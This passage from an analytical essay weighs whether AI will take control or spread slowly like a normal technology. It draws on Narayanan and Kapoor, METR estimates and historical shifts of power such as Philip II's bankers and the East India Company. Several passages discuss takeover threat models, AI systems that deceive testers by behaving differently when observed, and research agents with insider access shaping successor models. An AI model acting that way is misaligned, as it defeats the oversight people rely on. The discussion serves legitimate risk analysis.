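This would not protect most people today, because the richest tenth of American households own around 90% of household-held shares. Governments could spread ownership more widely, for example by giving every citizen a stake in a public fund. But citizens would then depend on the government to keep paying them, which is the same problem that oil revenue creates.

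Ownership also does not guarantee control. At Anthropic, for example, a trust elects most of the directors and the founders can elect the rest, whatever the public shareholders want. Even owners with full voting rights might have little more control if AI systems made decisions that were too fast or too complicated for them to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology is changing quickly. England's landed aristocracy had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution, yet it lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so at most they lost power relative to others, and they lost it to other people. A modern investor can also keep up more easily than a family whose wealth was in land, by owning a small share of every large company, including new ones.

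A more serious problem is that ownership depends on enforcement. A share certificate has value because courts will recognize it and police will enforce their decisions. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised the possibility that people could become too weak to defend their property rights. AI systems that reliably followed the law could protect those rights as well as human judges and police do now. Owning capital could therefore let people keep some power, but only if they still controlled the AI systems that enforced the law.

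## The case against expecting AI to take control

A takeover and gradual disempowerment both require AI systems to gain real power over things people care about. Some critics think this will happen slowly, if at all, because people and organizations decide where to use AI and are slow to change how they work. Others think the threat comes from the companies that own AI systems rather than the systems themselves, because those companies are already using AI to gain power over everyone else.

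### Why capable AI might spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slow change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect it to transform the economy. They distinguish invention, which produces a more capable AI model, from innovation, which turns the model into a product, and from adoption, in which people start using the product and reorganize their work around it. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but they expect that reorganization to take decades.

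Their main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts and gears carried its power to the machines. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which they could do because electric power can go anywhere. That took about 40 years, partly because factories also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

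Narayanan applied the same reasoning to software in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He estimated that coding and debugging had only ever made up about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the other two-thirds would take as long as before, so the work as a whole could speed up by a factor of at most:

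1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

AI agents also have to be reliable, which is different from being capable. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks in a test. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. If it fails at random, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured both in models that three leading companies released over about two years. Capability rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

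### Capability and power

Slow adoption would offer little protection if a capable enough system could take control without being given it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects something close to this. In the subtitle of his essay "Control Inversion", announced on the website Keep the Future Human, he warns that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is not power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system that is highly capable at finance but can only draft payments for a person to approve has little power. People who expect a takeover tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on aligning those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

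Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep AI under control mostly with methods that engineers already use. A company can give an AI system access only to what it needs for a task, make its actions reversible, and add automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it does not even seem particularly hard. They also expect companies to want control, since AI that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business. Cruise, a driverless car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its license in California and later closed. But they concede that competition did not make social media companies careful, partly because it is hard to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm.

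Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI working alone will get far ahead of people who use AI, though chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it. In their view, modern humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of better knowledge and tools, not better brains, and AI is another tool. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

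Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the fear of misaligned AI is less convincing. They imagine a robot that steals paperclips after being told to fetch some as quickly as possible. They argue that its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This would catch a system that misbehaves openly, but Carlsmith was worried about systems that can predict what their testers want to see. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with the help of other AI.

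"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Astronomers once gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and more observations settled the question. Unlike an asteroid, a deceptive AI system might behave differently when observed, which would make the uncertainty much harder to remove.

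The essay also excludes military AI, because much of it is secret and armies compete differently from companies. This is a large exception in an argument about power. American forces were using AI to help choose targets in Iran little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and armies at war have strong reasons not to wait for decades of careful adjustment.

### What changed in 2026

Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. This process could cause an intelligence explosion. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only a few sentences about it and thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden breakthrough. Later that year they said the field was nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan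 thought companies could achieve some form of it in the lab. He still expected its effects to be slow, because a better model does not shorten a ten-year clinical trial.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement a priority of their new research organization (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes.

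They also ask more of institutions than Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025. The earlier essay argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, while the new one calls for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to it. These positions are compatible, since adapting to a technology is a bigger job than controlling it, but the second is much less reassuring. In the new essay, they distance themselves both from people who treat existing institutions as fixed and from those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

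This creates a tension in their position, because in the 2025 account, slow institutions give people time to notice and correct mistakes. Reforms that remove the delays would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but could also remove some of that protection. Kapoor and colleagues respond by giving a central place to resilience, which is society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended this in 2025.

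Their case that recursive self-improvement has not arrived draws on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In this study, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, but using unpublished work avoids the common problem of agents finding the answers online.

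Agents did much better in an Anthropic project described in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. The problem was whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work. Researchers can score solutions to this problem with a number, which probably helped. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks that are easy to check and its abilities on other tasks.

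### Do the bottlenecks exist inside AI companies?

The best answer to the argument from slow adoption is that an intelligence explosion would start inside an AI company, which has few of the obstacles that slow a hospital or a factory. Its staff understand AI, it has no old machinery to replace, and its rivals are doing the same thing. According to Business Standard, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Staff in an internal survey typically estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. That is far above the limit of 1.5 times that Narayanan's estimate implies, though Anthropic thinks the staff's figure overstates the real gain.

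A better measure is how fast the models improve. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would mean AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Salvaggio, who is skeptical of recursive self-improvement, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence from the public, shortly before it sold shares on the stock market.

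These companies are also giving their AI agents more work and some power. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who gained control of one could influence the AI systems the company builds next, and a misaligned agent might be able to do the same. But the researchers also found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

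Slow change would not rule out gradual disempowerment either, since people could lose their influence over several decades. Narayanan responds that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster even if the systems were aligned, and that people should use politics to prevent it. He says this will be hard and may fail. His advice is reasonable, but it makes his optimism depend on political choices that people have not yet made.

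Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much weaker if AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting or persuasion, or if agents began to produce open-ended research that experts accepted. Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. The most direct evidence against their view would be organizations that handed high-stakes decisions to AI within a few years and outcompeted those that kept people in charge.

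It is harder to say what evidence would count against expecting a loss of control. A few years without incident would not be enough, because people who expect it think a capable misaligned system might wait for a better opportunity. But the expectation that capability and competition will eventually displace people would be much less plausible if AI agents did most AI research, ordinary access controls continued to hold for years, and companies that kept people in charge did as well as those that didn't.

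### Whose instrument is it?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the dominance of large technology companies, thinks AI is shifting power from many people to the organizations that use it. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) cites more than a decade of automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice. People often do not know that such a system has judged them, and those who find out may be unable to challenge the result. An applicant rejected by a bank's software loses power to the bank, however well or badly the software works.

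AI Now argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, helps the companies that claim to be building it. If machines that can do everything people can are inevitable and close, a dispute over a monopoly or a power line seems trivial. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the name of the whole field. She says it has been a marketing term since a 1955 grant proposal, and that it lumps together unrelated programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and generating text. But the argument for expecting a takeover doesn't depend on the name, because it is about agents that make and carry out plans.

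AI Now's report said that AI had no profitable uses, current or in prospect, and contrasted Anthropic's $5.6 billion in losses with its $61.5 billion valuation. Anthropic's sales have since risen sharply, and it went public at more than 20 times that valuation. This undermines the report's claim that the industry's power is "vastly inflated", but makes its concern about concentrated power more pressing.

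A company's size alone does not show that it rules anyone. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) considers the danger to people's rights greatest when they need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and cannot effectively appeal them. A hospital that lost its only cloud account without explanation or appeal would be in this position, even if no AI system had goals of its own.

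In a 2022 commentary for Fortune, the ethicist Wendell Wallach likewise argued that algorithms have no minds and "remain vehicles of influence" for the companies that shape and deploy them. He was replying to Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of United Nations peacekeeping, who had argued that the owners of Google, Facebook and Amazon do not control people's destiny as earlier business leaders did, because algorithms have acquired a life of their own. Guéhenno thought that how a society controls its algorithms would soon matter more than whether it is a democracy. Wallach thought Guéhenno overestimated the algorithms and underestimated their owners, though he agreed that the distinction between forms of government was losing importance.

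Yet Wallach also wrote that nobody had expected social media to fragment public debate as much as it did. He thought the companies benefited because a divided public finds it harder to regulate them. This gives Guéhenno's view some support, since a tool that does something its owner never intended is not fully under the owner's control.

Facebook's news feed gives each of them some support. In 2018, the company changed the feed to favor posts that friends and relatives would discuss. Its researchers later found that the change rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. The company had not planned this effect, but Mark Zuckerberg chose to keep much of it, resisting some of the proposed fixes because they might have made people interact less.

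### Is fear of runaway AI a distraction?

Concentrated ownership and loss of control are compatible risks. A company could use AI to dominate everyone else and later lose control of it, and having few owners might make this more likely, since fewer people could object. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing writers have made this harder to see by dismissing language models as mere autocomplete. It points out that people who dislike the industry have good reason to take its products seriously.

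How AI systems behave is better evidence of whether they will take control than the motives of the people who give warnings. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that continued success in building AI makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent". A critic could read this as an advertisement for a very powerful product, while someone who expects a loss of control could read it as an admission from a man with a financial reason to be reassuring. Both interpretations fit, so his motives don't settle the question.

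In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks from AI distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Among more than 10,000 participants, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but it doesn't show whether they distract legislators, who have time for only a few bills.

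The view that algorithms are always instruments of their owners would be hard to defend if an AI system kept doing something that lost its owner money, even after the owner had tried to stop it. Guéhenno's view would be hard to defend if, whenever an algorithm seemed to have a life of its own, its owner could easily have changed it and had profited from leaving it alone.

Governments may have to act before they know who is right, and some remedies for one danger make the other worse. If the main danger is runaway AI, it makes sense to let only a few closely supervised companies build the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it would concentrate power in those companies, but they acknowledge that an uncontrollable system could be harder to contain if powerful models were widely available. They recommend starting with measures that would help in either case, such as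 requiring companies to disclose more about their models and protecting employees who report problems.

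## Has power passed from one kind of holder to the next?

The early steps of the succession claim are the easiest to test, because historians know how they turned out. States took over from chiefs, kings depended on bankers, and at least one company ruled a large country. For the claim to be true, each new holder must also have taken power from the one before, in the right order.

### Chiefs and states

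The anthropologist Carneiro (1970) argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that the first states grew out of war, because villages gave up their independence only when forced. But people also fought wars in many places where no state formed. He thought states formed where the losers could not leave.

In the Amazon basin, villages often fought for revenge or prestige. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before, so war only spread people out. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in 78 short valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on either side. As the population grew, villages began to fight over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. If the winners let them stay, they had to grow extra food to pay as tribute. Villages that conquered others became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquered one another until one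 ruled the whole valley. Carneiro called the result a state because it had a central government that could collect taxes, draft people and enforce laws.

Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, later gave up part of this theory. The Olmec and Maya had built complex chiefdoms, if not states, in places that were much less confined. He concluded that confined land speeds up the formation of chiefdoms and states but is not essential. He still held that war was essential, and wrote that he had yet to find a chiefdom or state that arose without it. Other scholars, such as Henri Claessen, give more weight to beliefs that led people to accept a low rank. Carneiro's account of Peru is largely inferred from archaeology.

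If he is right, the first states were chiefdoms that had won their wars. Power passed from some chiefs to others, and the winners' organizations grew until they counted as governments. One documented case is Hawaii, where the chief Kamehameha became the first king of the islands. Earle (2011), in *Chiefs, Chieftaincies, Chiefdoms, and Chiefly Confederacies*, uses Kamehameha's career to show how a chief could build a state on top of existing chiefdoms.

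According to the archaeologist Earle, a chief first gained control of a bottleneck, such as the best farmland or a river that traders had to use. He took a surplus from the people who depended on the bottleneck and spent it on warriors, who defended his claim, and on priests, whose ideology justified his claim. Chiefs already combined the force, wealth and knowledge that Toffler linked to successive ages. They did not have to be useful to gain this power. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Earle notes that Hawaii's irrigation systems were small enough for neighbors to run by themselves. The chiefs' power came from owning the irrigated land.

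States that conquered chiefdoms often left much of local life alone. When the Incas took over the Wanka people of highland Peru, they built roads, warehouses and administrative centers, but Earle found that little changed in the villages. European empires in Africa turned local rulers into instruments of colonial rule and began calling kings "chiefs", but the empires were too weak to eliminate the older system, according to *Grassroots Governance*. Ghana's constitution still guarantees chieftaincy, and chiefs control much of the country's land, though they cannot take part in party politics.

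Earle goes further and argues that chiefs never disappeared. He compares them to Taliban commanders, who taxed Afghan poppy farmers at 10% and charged smugglers for safe passage, and to Mafia dons and oligarchs. This definition is so broad that it is hard to imagine a society without chiefs. Ghana is a better example of what states took from chiefs. Its chiefs kept influence over land and custom but lost the right to wage war, and state courts can overrule them.

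### Philip II and his bankers

Bankers already had power over kings in the sixteenth century, when many European rulers still relied on private contractors to collect their taxes. This conflicts with the view that bankers became powerful only after governments had been dominant.

Philip II ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598 and was at peace for a total of six months. About 60% of his spending went to the military. His income was much less regular than his soldiers' pay, since American silver supplied 40% of it in some years and almost nothing in others. The economic historians Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, estimate that his debts reached 60% of Spain's GDP, while an earlier version of the paper, Drelichman and Voth (2008), put them at over 50%. His debts averaged 34.9 million ducats and his revenue 6.6 million a year:

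34.9 million ÷ 6.6 million ≈ 5.3 years of revenue

Philip stopped paying his bankers four times, and no court could make him pay. It is unclear why anyone lent to him, or why rival bankers didn't offer him loans during a default, when he was desperate and would have paid well.

Drelichman and Voth collected 438 loan contracts that Philip and his bankers signed between 1566 and 1600. Bankers from Genoa supplied about two-thirds of the money. Many loans had several lenders, and these overlapping partnerships linked 27 of the 63 families that lent to Philip into a single network, which provided 72% of the total.

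Philip borrowed mainly from bankers who had lent to him recently, both before and after he stopped payments in 1575. Their share of his borrowing was 91% in the seven years before and 89% in the seven years after. His contracts are therefore evidence against the idea that he kept finding naive new lenders to ruin.

Another theory is that the Genoese beat Philip by refusing to move money to his army in Flanders, which mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp. But other bankers moved it instead. About 1.25 million ducats a year was available in Flanders during the default, compared with an average of 1.1 million in the four years before. Philip had sent more than enough to pay the mutineers, but the governor had died and there were too few loyal officials to carry out the king's orders.

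Refusing to lend did work. Philip had frozen 12.3 million ducats of debt, almost two years' revenue, and his officials offered individual bankers better terms on their old loans if they would make new ones. Nobody accepted. Drelichman and Voth think the Genoese held together because they could hurt one another. In 1569, for example, Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent the king 80,000 ducats, and half of the repayment was to come through other Genoese bankers. Bankers also used one another's bonds as security for loans. If the Spinola family had made a private deal with the king, the other bankers could have kept money due to the Spinolas or seized their collateral.

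The Fuggers, a German banking family outside the network, had a different reason not to lend. Philip had exempted them from the default because he needed them to move money, and their agent in Spain wanted to offer him a loan. In September 1576, Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that they had to stop the agent. He feared that the Spaniards would drain the family's funds and then default on them too. The king needed more than the Fuggers could lend, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese. After that he would have little reason to repay the Fuggers. Economists call this a "cheat-the-cheater" mechanism, because a lender who breaks ranks can expect the borrower to cheat him.

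The letter is good evidence about the Fuggers, but the evidence about the Genoese is more indirect. Drelichman and Voth acknowledge that they don't know exactly what those bankers were thinking.

Philip and his bankers compromised in 1577. He agreed to repay an average of 62% of what he owed, in long-term bonds backed by new taxes, and they lent him another 4.2 million ducats. Even with their losses on the old loans, lending to him was profitable for the bankers overall. Sales tax revenue settled at more than twice its level before the default, so his subjects paid for much of the compromise.

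The bankers could decide whether Philip could borrow, but there is little sign that they chose his wars. Their loans made him more dependent on them, but also more dangerous to the Dutch, because he could fight longer than his taxes would have allowed.

### J. P. Morgan and the Federal Reserve

An American banker had more power over his government than the Genoese had over Philip, though only for a few weeks. In October 1907, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated banks. The United States had had no central bank since 1836, so no public body could lend freely to sound banks that had run short of cash.

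J. P. Morgan did the job instead. His assistants examined the books of troubled firms, and he decided which ones to save and persuaded other bankers to put up the money. The Treasury deposited $25 million in New York banks and in effect let Morgan's group decide who would get it. One night in November, he locked the heads of the trust companies in his library until they agreed to a $25 million loan. When U.S. Steel, which Morgan had put together, wanted to buy a competitor, its executives told President Theodore Roosevelt that the purchase would prevent the failure of a brokerage firm, and he promised not to oppose it.

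This is a clear example of structural power, but that power did not last. Many people were alarmed that the country had relied on one 70-year-old man, and a congressional committee investigated the "money trust" of leading bankers. In December 1913, Congress created the Federal Reserve, a central bank that could lend in a panic.

Bankers had helped draft an earlier plan that would have given them more control. The final law put a public board in Washington over twelve regional banks, though private banks still elect most of each regional bank's directors. The Federal Reserve did the job badly in the early 1930s, when thousands of banks failed, but the job did not return to a private banker. Contrary to the succession claim, a public institution had displaced Morgan.

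### The rescues of 2008

A century later, the government had the tools it had lacked in 1907, but found that it could not let its largest banks fail. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan on September 29, and American shares had their worst day since 1987. The House passed a revised version of the plan four days later.

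The banks also gave way to the government. In October 2008, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them to accept a combined $125 billion of government capital. Some did not want it, but all nine agreed that day. Yet the government asked for little control in return. Its shares in the banks carried no ordinary voting rights, and even AIG, which it mostly owned, paid $165 million in bonuses the following March because employees' contracts promised them.

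The Federal Reserve and the largest surviving banks came out of the 2008 financial crisis with more power. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had bought failing competitors, which made it even harder for the government to let them fail. The Federal Reserve gained the authority to test whether large banks could survive another crisis, and to limit shareholder payments by those that could not. The people who lost out were mostly shareholders of failed firms and the millions of households that lost their homes.

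Governments also grew while finance was supposedly replacing them. American federal spending rose from around 2% of GDP in 1907 to more than 20% today.

### How a company came to rule Bengal

Companies governed people long before computers existed. In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let their East India Company raise forces, make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and mint money, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of the company's archives. For its first 150 years, though, the company mostly had to ask for permission to trade. The Mughal emperors ruled more than 100 million people in India and had far stronger armies.

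Mughal power declined in the eighteenth century. In 1757, the East India Company's army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the province's taxes. Clive kept a local prince as nominal ruler for a while, partly so that other Europeans would not object. By 1769, he was telling Parliament that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain combined.

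Bengal suffered a famine that year and the next. The management scholar Gautam Mukunda writes in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star, 2026) that the company raised taxes during the famine and that at least a million people died, perhaps as many as ten million.

Mukunda puts the company's army at about 260,000 men. The historian William Dalrymple, in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, puts it at 200,000 in 1803. Both say it was about twice the size of Britain's army.

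The company also had power in London. Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or drew its pay in the 1770s, while Dalrymple says that around 40% of members were shareholders. In 1769, the Crown asked for a naval commander to have a vote on the company's councils in India. The directors refused, and let him join their discussions of war and peace only when the king's forces were involved. In the 1780s, the Mughal nobleman Ghulām Husain Khān wrote that the company had the English king under its control and dominated Parliament, as David Armitage recounts in a TLS review (2021).

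### How the state took control

The company's need for money gave Parliament a chance to assert control over it. In 1767 the company had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to keep its Bengal revenues, but by 1772 it was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, began to regulate the company's government in India, and declared that its military and civil powers belonged by right to the state. The directors replied that they would rather do without the money than accept the terms, but they had to accept both.

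Parliament also helped the company by letting it ship its unsold tea directly to America. Colonists in Boston threw some of the tea into the harbor, and Dalrymple holds that the measure caused Britain to lose its American colonies. That claim is too strong because the colonists had other grievances, but Parliament had clearly made trouble for itself by trying to keep one company solvent.

In 1784, Parliament set up a board of commissioners to supervise the company's rule. Warren Hastings, the company's governor-general, continued to fight wars on his own authority until he left India the next year. The House of Commons impeached him, but the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. The company stopped trading in 1833 and became only an administrator. A huge rebellion broke out in 1857, and the next year the Crown took over the company's territory and army. This was 85 years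 after Parliament first regulated the company's rule.

Parliament had more than one reason to act against the East India Company. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. It finds that after conquering Bengal, the company stopped treating its power as a loan from the Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. The study argues that this claim alarmed the state as much as the company's bad government did. This is plausible, but the directors discussed their sovereign rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was already moving to regulate the company, so some of their language may have been a response to regulation rather than a cause of it.

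### Why company-states rose and fell

The East India Company was the largest of several company-states. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, attribute their success to the weakness of European governments at the time. Asia was about five months away by ship, and few kings had the money or the officials to run anything at that distance. Chartered companies could keep investors' capital for many years, whereas earlier merchants had usually raised money for a single voyage. The companies also had their own ships and soldiers, so they did not have to pay anyone else for protection.

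Companies could also give their distant agents better reasons to behave. The English East India Company let employees trade for themselves alongside their work. But the king of Portugal sent officials to Asia for three years at a time, and many spent those years stealing his revenue. The Dutch East India Company took several of Portugal's most valuable ports.

Other kings tried to copy the companies without giving up control, and investors stayed away. Shares in the French companies were so unattractive that noblemen could buy them instead of paying a fine.

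Company-states lost their advantages in the late eighteenth century. Wars became more expensive, and governing millions of people cost more than trade brought in. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European states learned to run distant territories themselves, often starting with land that a company had conquered. They employed salaried officials who had passed competitive exams, and their navies protected merchant ships from pirates. Governments chartered new company-states during the scramble for colonies in the late nineteenth century, but these soon failed or lost money. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its right to rule much of Canada in 1870 and carried on as an ordinary business.

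Armitage complains that Phillips and Sharman's book on the same subject rarely mentions the people the companies ruled. This omission matters for deciding who gained power. Dalrymple notes that Britain continued to exploit India after 1858 much as it had before. The British state had won its contest with the company, but Indians had not gained control over either.

### Are AI companies the new East India Company?

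Mukunda thinks the heads of AI companies are in a similar struggle for power. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders at their June 2026 summit, and the leaders treated them like peers. AI billionaires also spent more than $29 million on a Democratic congressional primary in New York. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues the money still worked as a warning to other politicians.

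He recognizes that no AI company has an army, and that the executives were at the summit because governments invited them. His main argument is that power, unlike wealth, is zero-sum, so if AI executives gain it, the people who represent everyone else must lose it. This is true of a single decision that only one side can make. But Philip's bankers gained power over him while helping him gain power over others, and the East India Company made Britain stronger in the world while making members of Parliament harder to trust. An AI company could likewise strengthen the American government against other countries while gaining influence over it at home.

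Dalrymple instead compares companies by the choke points they control. The East India Company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage shipped between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, and SpaceX launches around three-quarters of everything that goes into orbit. But by the 1820s, government commissioners had been supervising the East India Company for more than 30 years, and its dominance of an essential route had not enabled it to free itself from the state.

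Phillips and Sharman's explanation offers a better way to compare the two. Company-states did well when governments needed something done and could not do it themselves, as with AI today, and lost power when governments became able to do the work. To repeat this, a government would need enough experts and computing power of its own to do the work, or at least to supervise the companies closely.

AI companies have an advantage over the East India Company because they don't have to pay to rule anyone. Conquest made the East India Company rich at first, but the cost of armies and administration later left it dependent on Parliament. Selling AI to a government costs much less than replacing one, but it leaves the government with its taxes, courts and soldiers, all of which the British state used to take control of the East India Company.

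### Displacement or layering?

New holders of power have sometimes displaced older ones and sometimes joined them, but displacement has mostly favored the state, contrary to the succession claim. States took the power to make war from chiefs, and later from companies, and the Federal Reserve took over emergency lending from Morgan. Lenders gained power without displacing those who already held it. Philip remained king, and the American government became much larger after Morgan's time.

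The order is also wrong, because Genoese bankers and chartered companies were already powerful while modern states were still forming. Part of their power came from the states' weakness, and governments later became stronger than either. If there is a pattern, it is that rulers rely on outsiders for things they cannot do themselves, then try to take back control when the dependence becomes expensive or frightening. They do not always succeed. For example, the banks that were too big to fail in 2008 are now bigger.

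Bengal is the main exception, because the East India Company did displace a government there. The Mughal emperor kept his title for almost a century after he signed away Bengal's taxes, but the company collected the revenue and commanded the army. It could displace a weakening government in India much more easily than the government in Britain, where it depended on Parliament for its charter and, eventually, its solvency. A country that relies on foreign AI companies therefore has more reason to worry about this history than the country where those companies are based.

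## Who gives way when a company and a government clash?

Parliament took 85 years to finish its contest with the East India Company. Recent clashes between governments and technology companies have been much shorter. They are the most direct test of power in Dahl's sense, because one side usually has to do something it would rather not do. Which side gives way depends largely on what each can withhold from the other and how long the other can manage without it.

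### Ant Group and the Chinese government

In the fall of 2020, Ant Group was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Jack Ma controlled the company, which ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. Ant also ran a huge lending business through the app, but banks and other investors put up about 98% of the money. Ant took a fee and lost little if a borrower didn't repay.

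Ant wanted to keep this arrangement, and regulators wanted Ant to share the risk. On October 24, Ma told an audience that included senior officials that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Nine days later, four regulators summoned him. On the same day they published draft rules under which an online lender had to supply at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant's consumer loans came to about 1.7 trillion yuan, of which it had supplied roughly:

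0.02 × 1.7 trillion = 34 billion yuan

If the new rule had applied to all of them, Ant would have had to supply:

0.30 × 1.7 trillion = 510 billion yuan

That is more than twice what the share sale would have raised. On November 3, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant called off the Hong Kong half. Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months.

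In theory, Ant could have shut down Alipay, which hundreds of millions of people used every day to make payments. But that would have destroyed Ant's own business, and officials could have put someone else in charge of the app. The government's threat was much easier to carry out, because it could block Ant's share sale without disrupting payments.

The rest of Ant's retreat took longer. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had also founded, $2.8 billion. They also ordered Ant to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July, regulators fined Ant almost $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its expected value in 2020.

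The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing. The regulators had a reasonable case, since Ant's partners would have suffered most of the losses if many borrowers had defaulted. But officials had tolerated this arrangement for years and acted within days of Ma's speech, so the speech probably affected at least the timing.

The government's wider campaign against technology companies wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value and made entrepreneurs wary of investing. It could not restore their confidence by order, the way it had stopped a share sale. When the economy slowed, officials tried to win entrepreneurs back, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting of leading business founders.

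### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depended on Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukraine wanted coverage wherever its forces fought. Musk wanted to help Ukraine defend itself but feared that an attack on Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, could lead to nuclear war.

In September 2022, Ukrainian drone boats heading for Russian warships at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection and drifted ashore. A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. A few days after giving that reason, Musk cited American sanctions, which did restrict services to Crimea.

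In both versions, Musk kept Ukraine from using Starlink for the attack. They differ on whether he took away a service Ukraine already had. That would have been worse, because soldiers can plan around a gap in coverage they know about.

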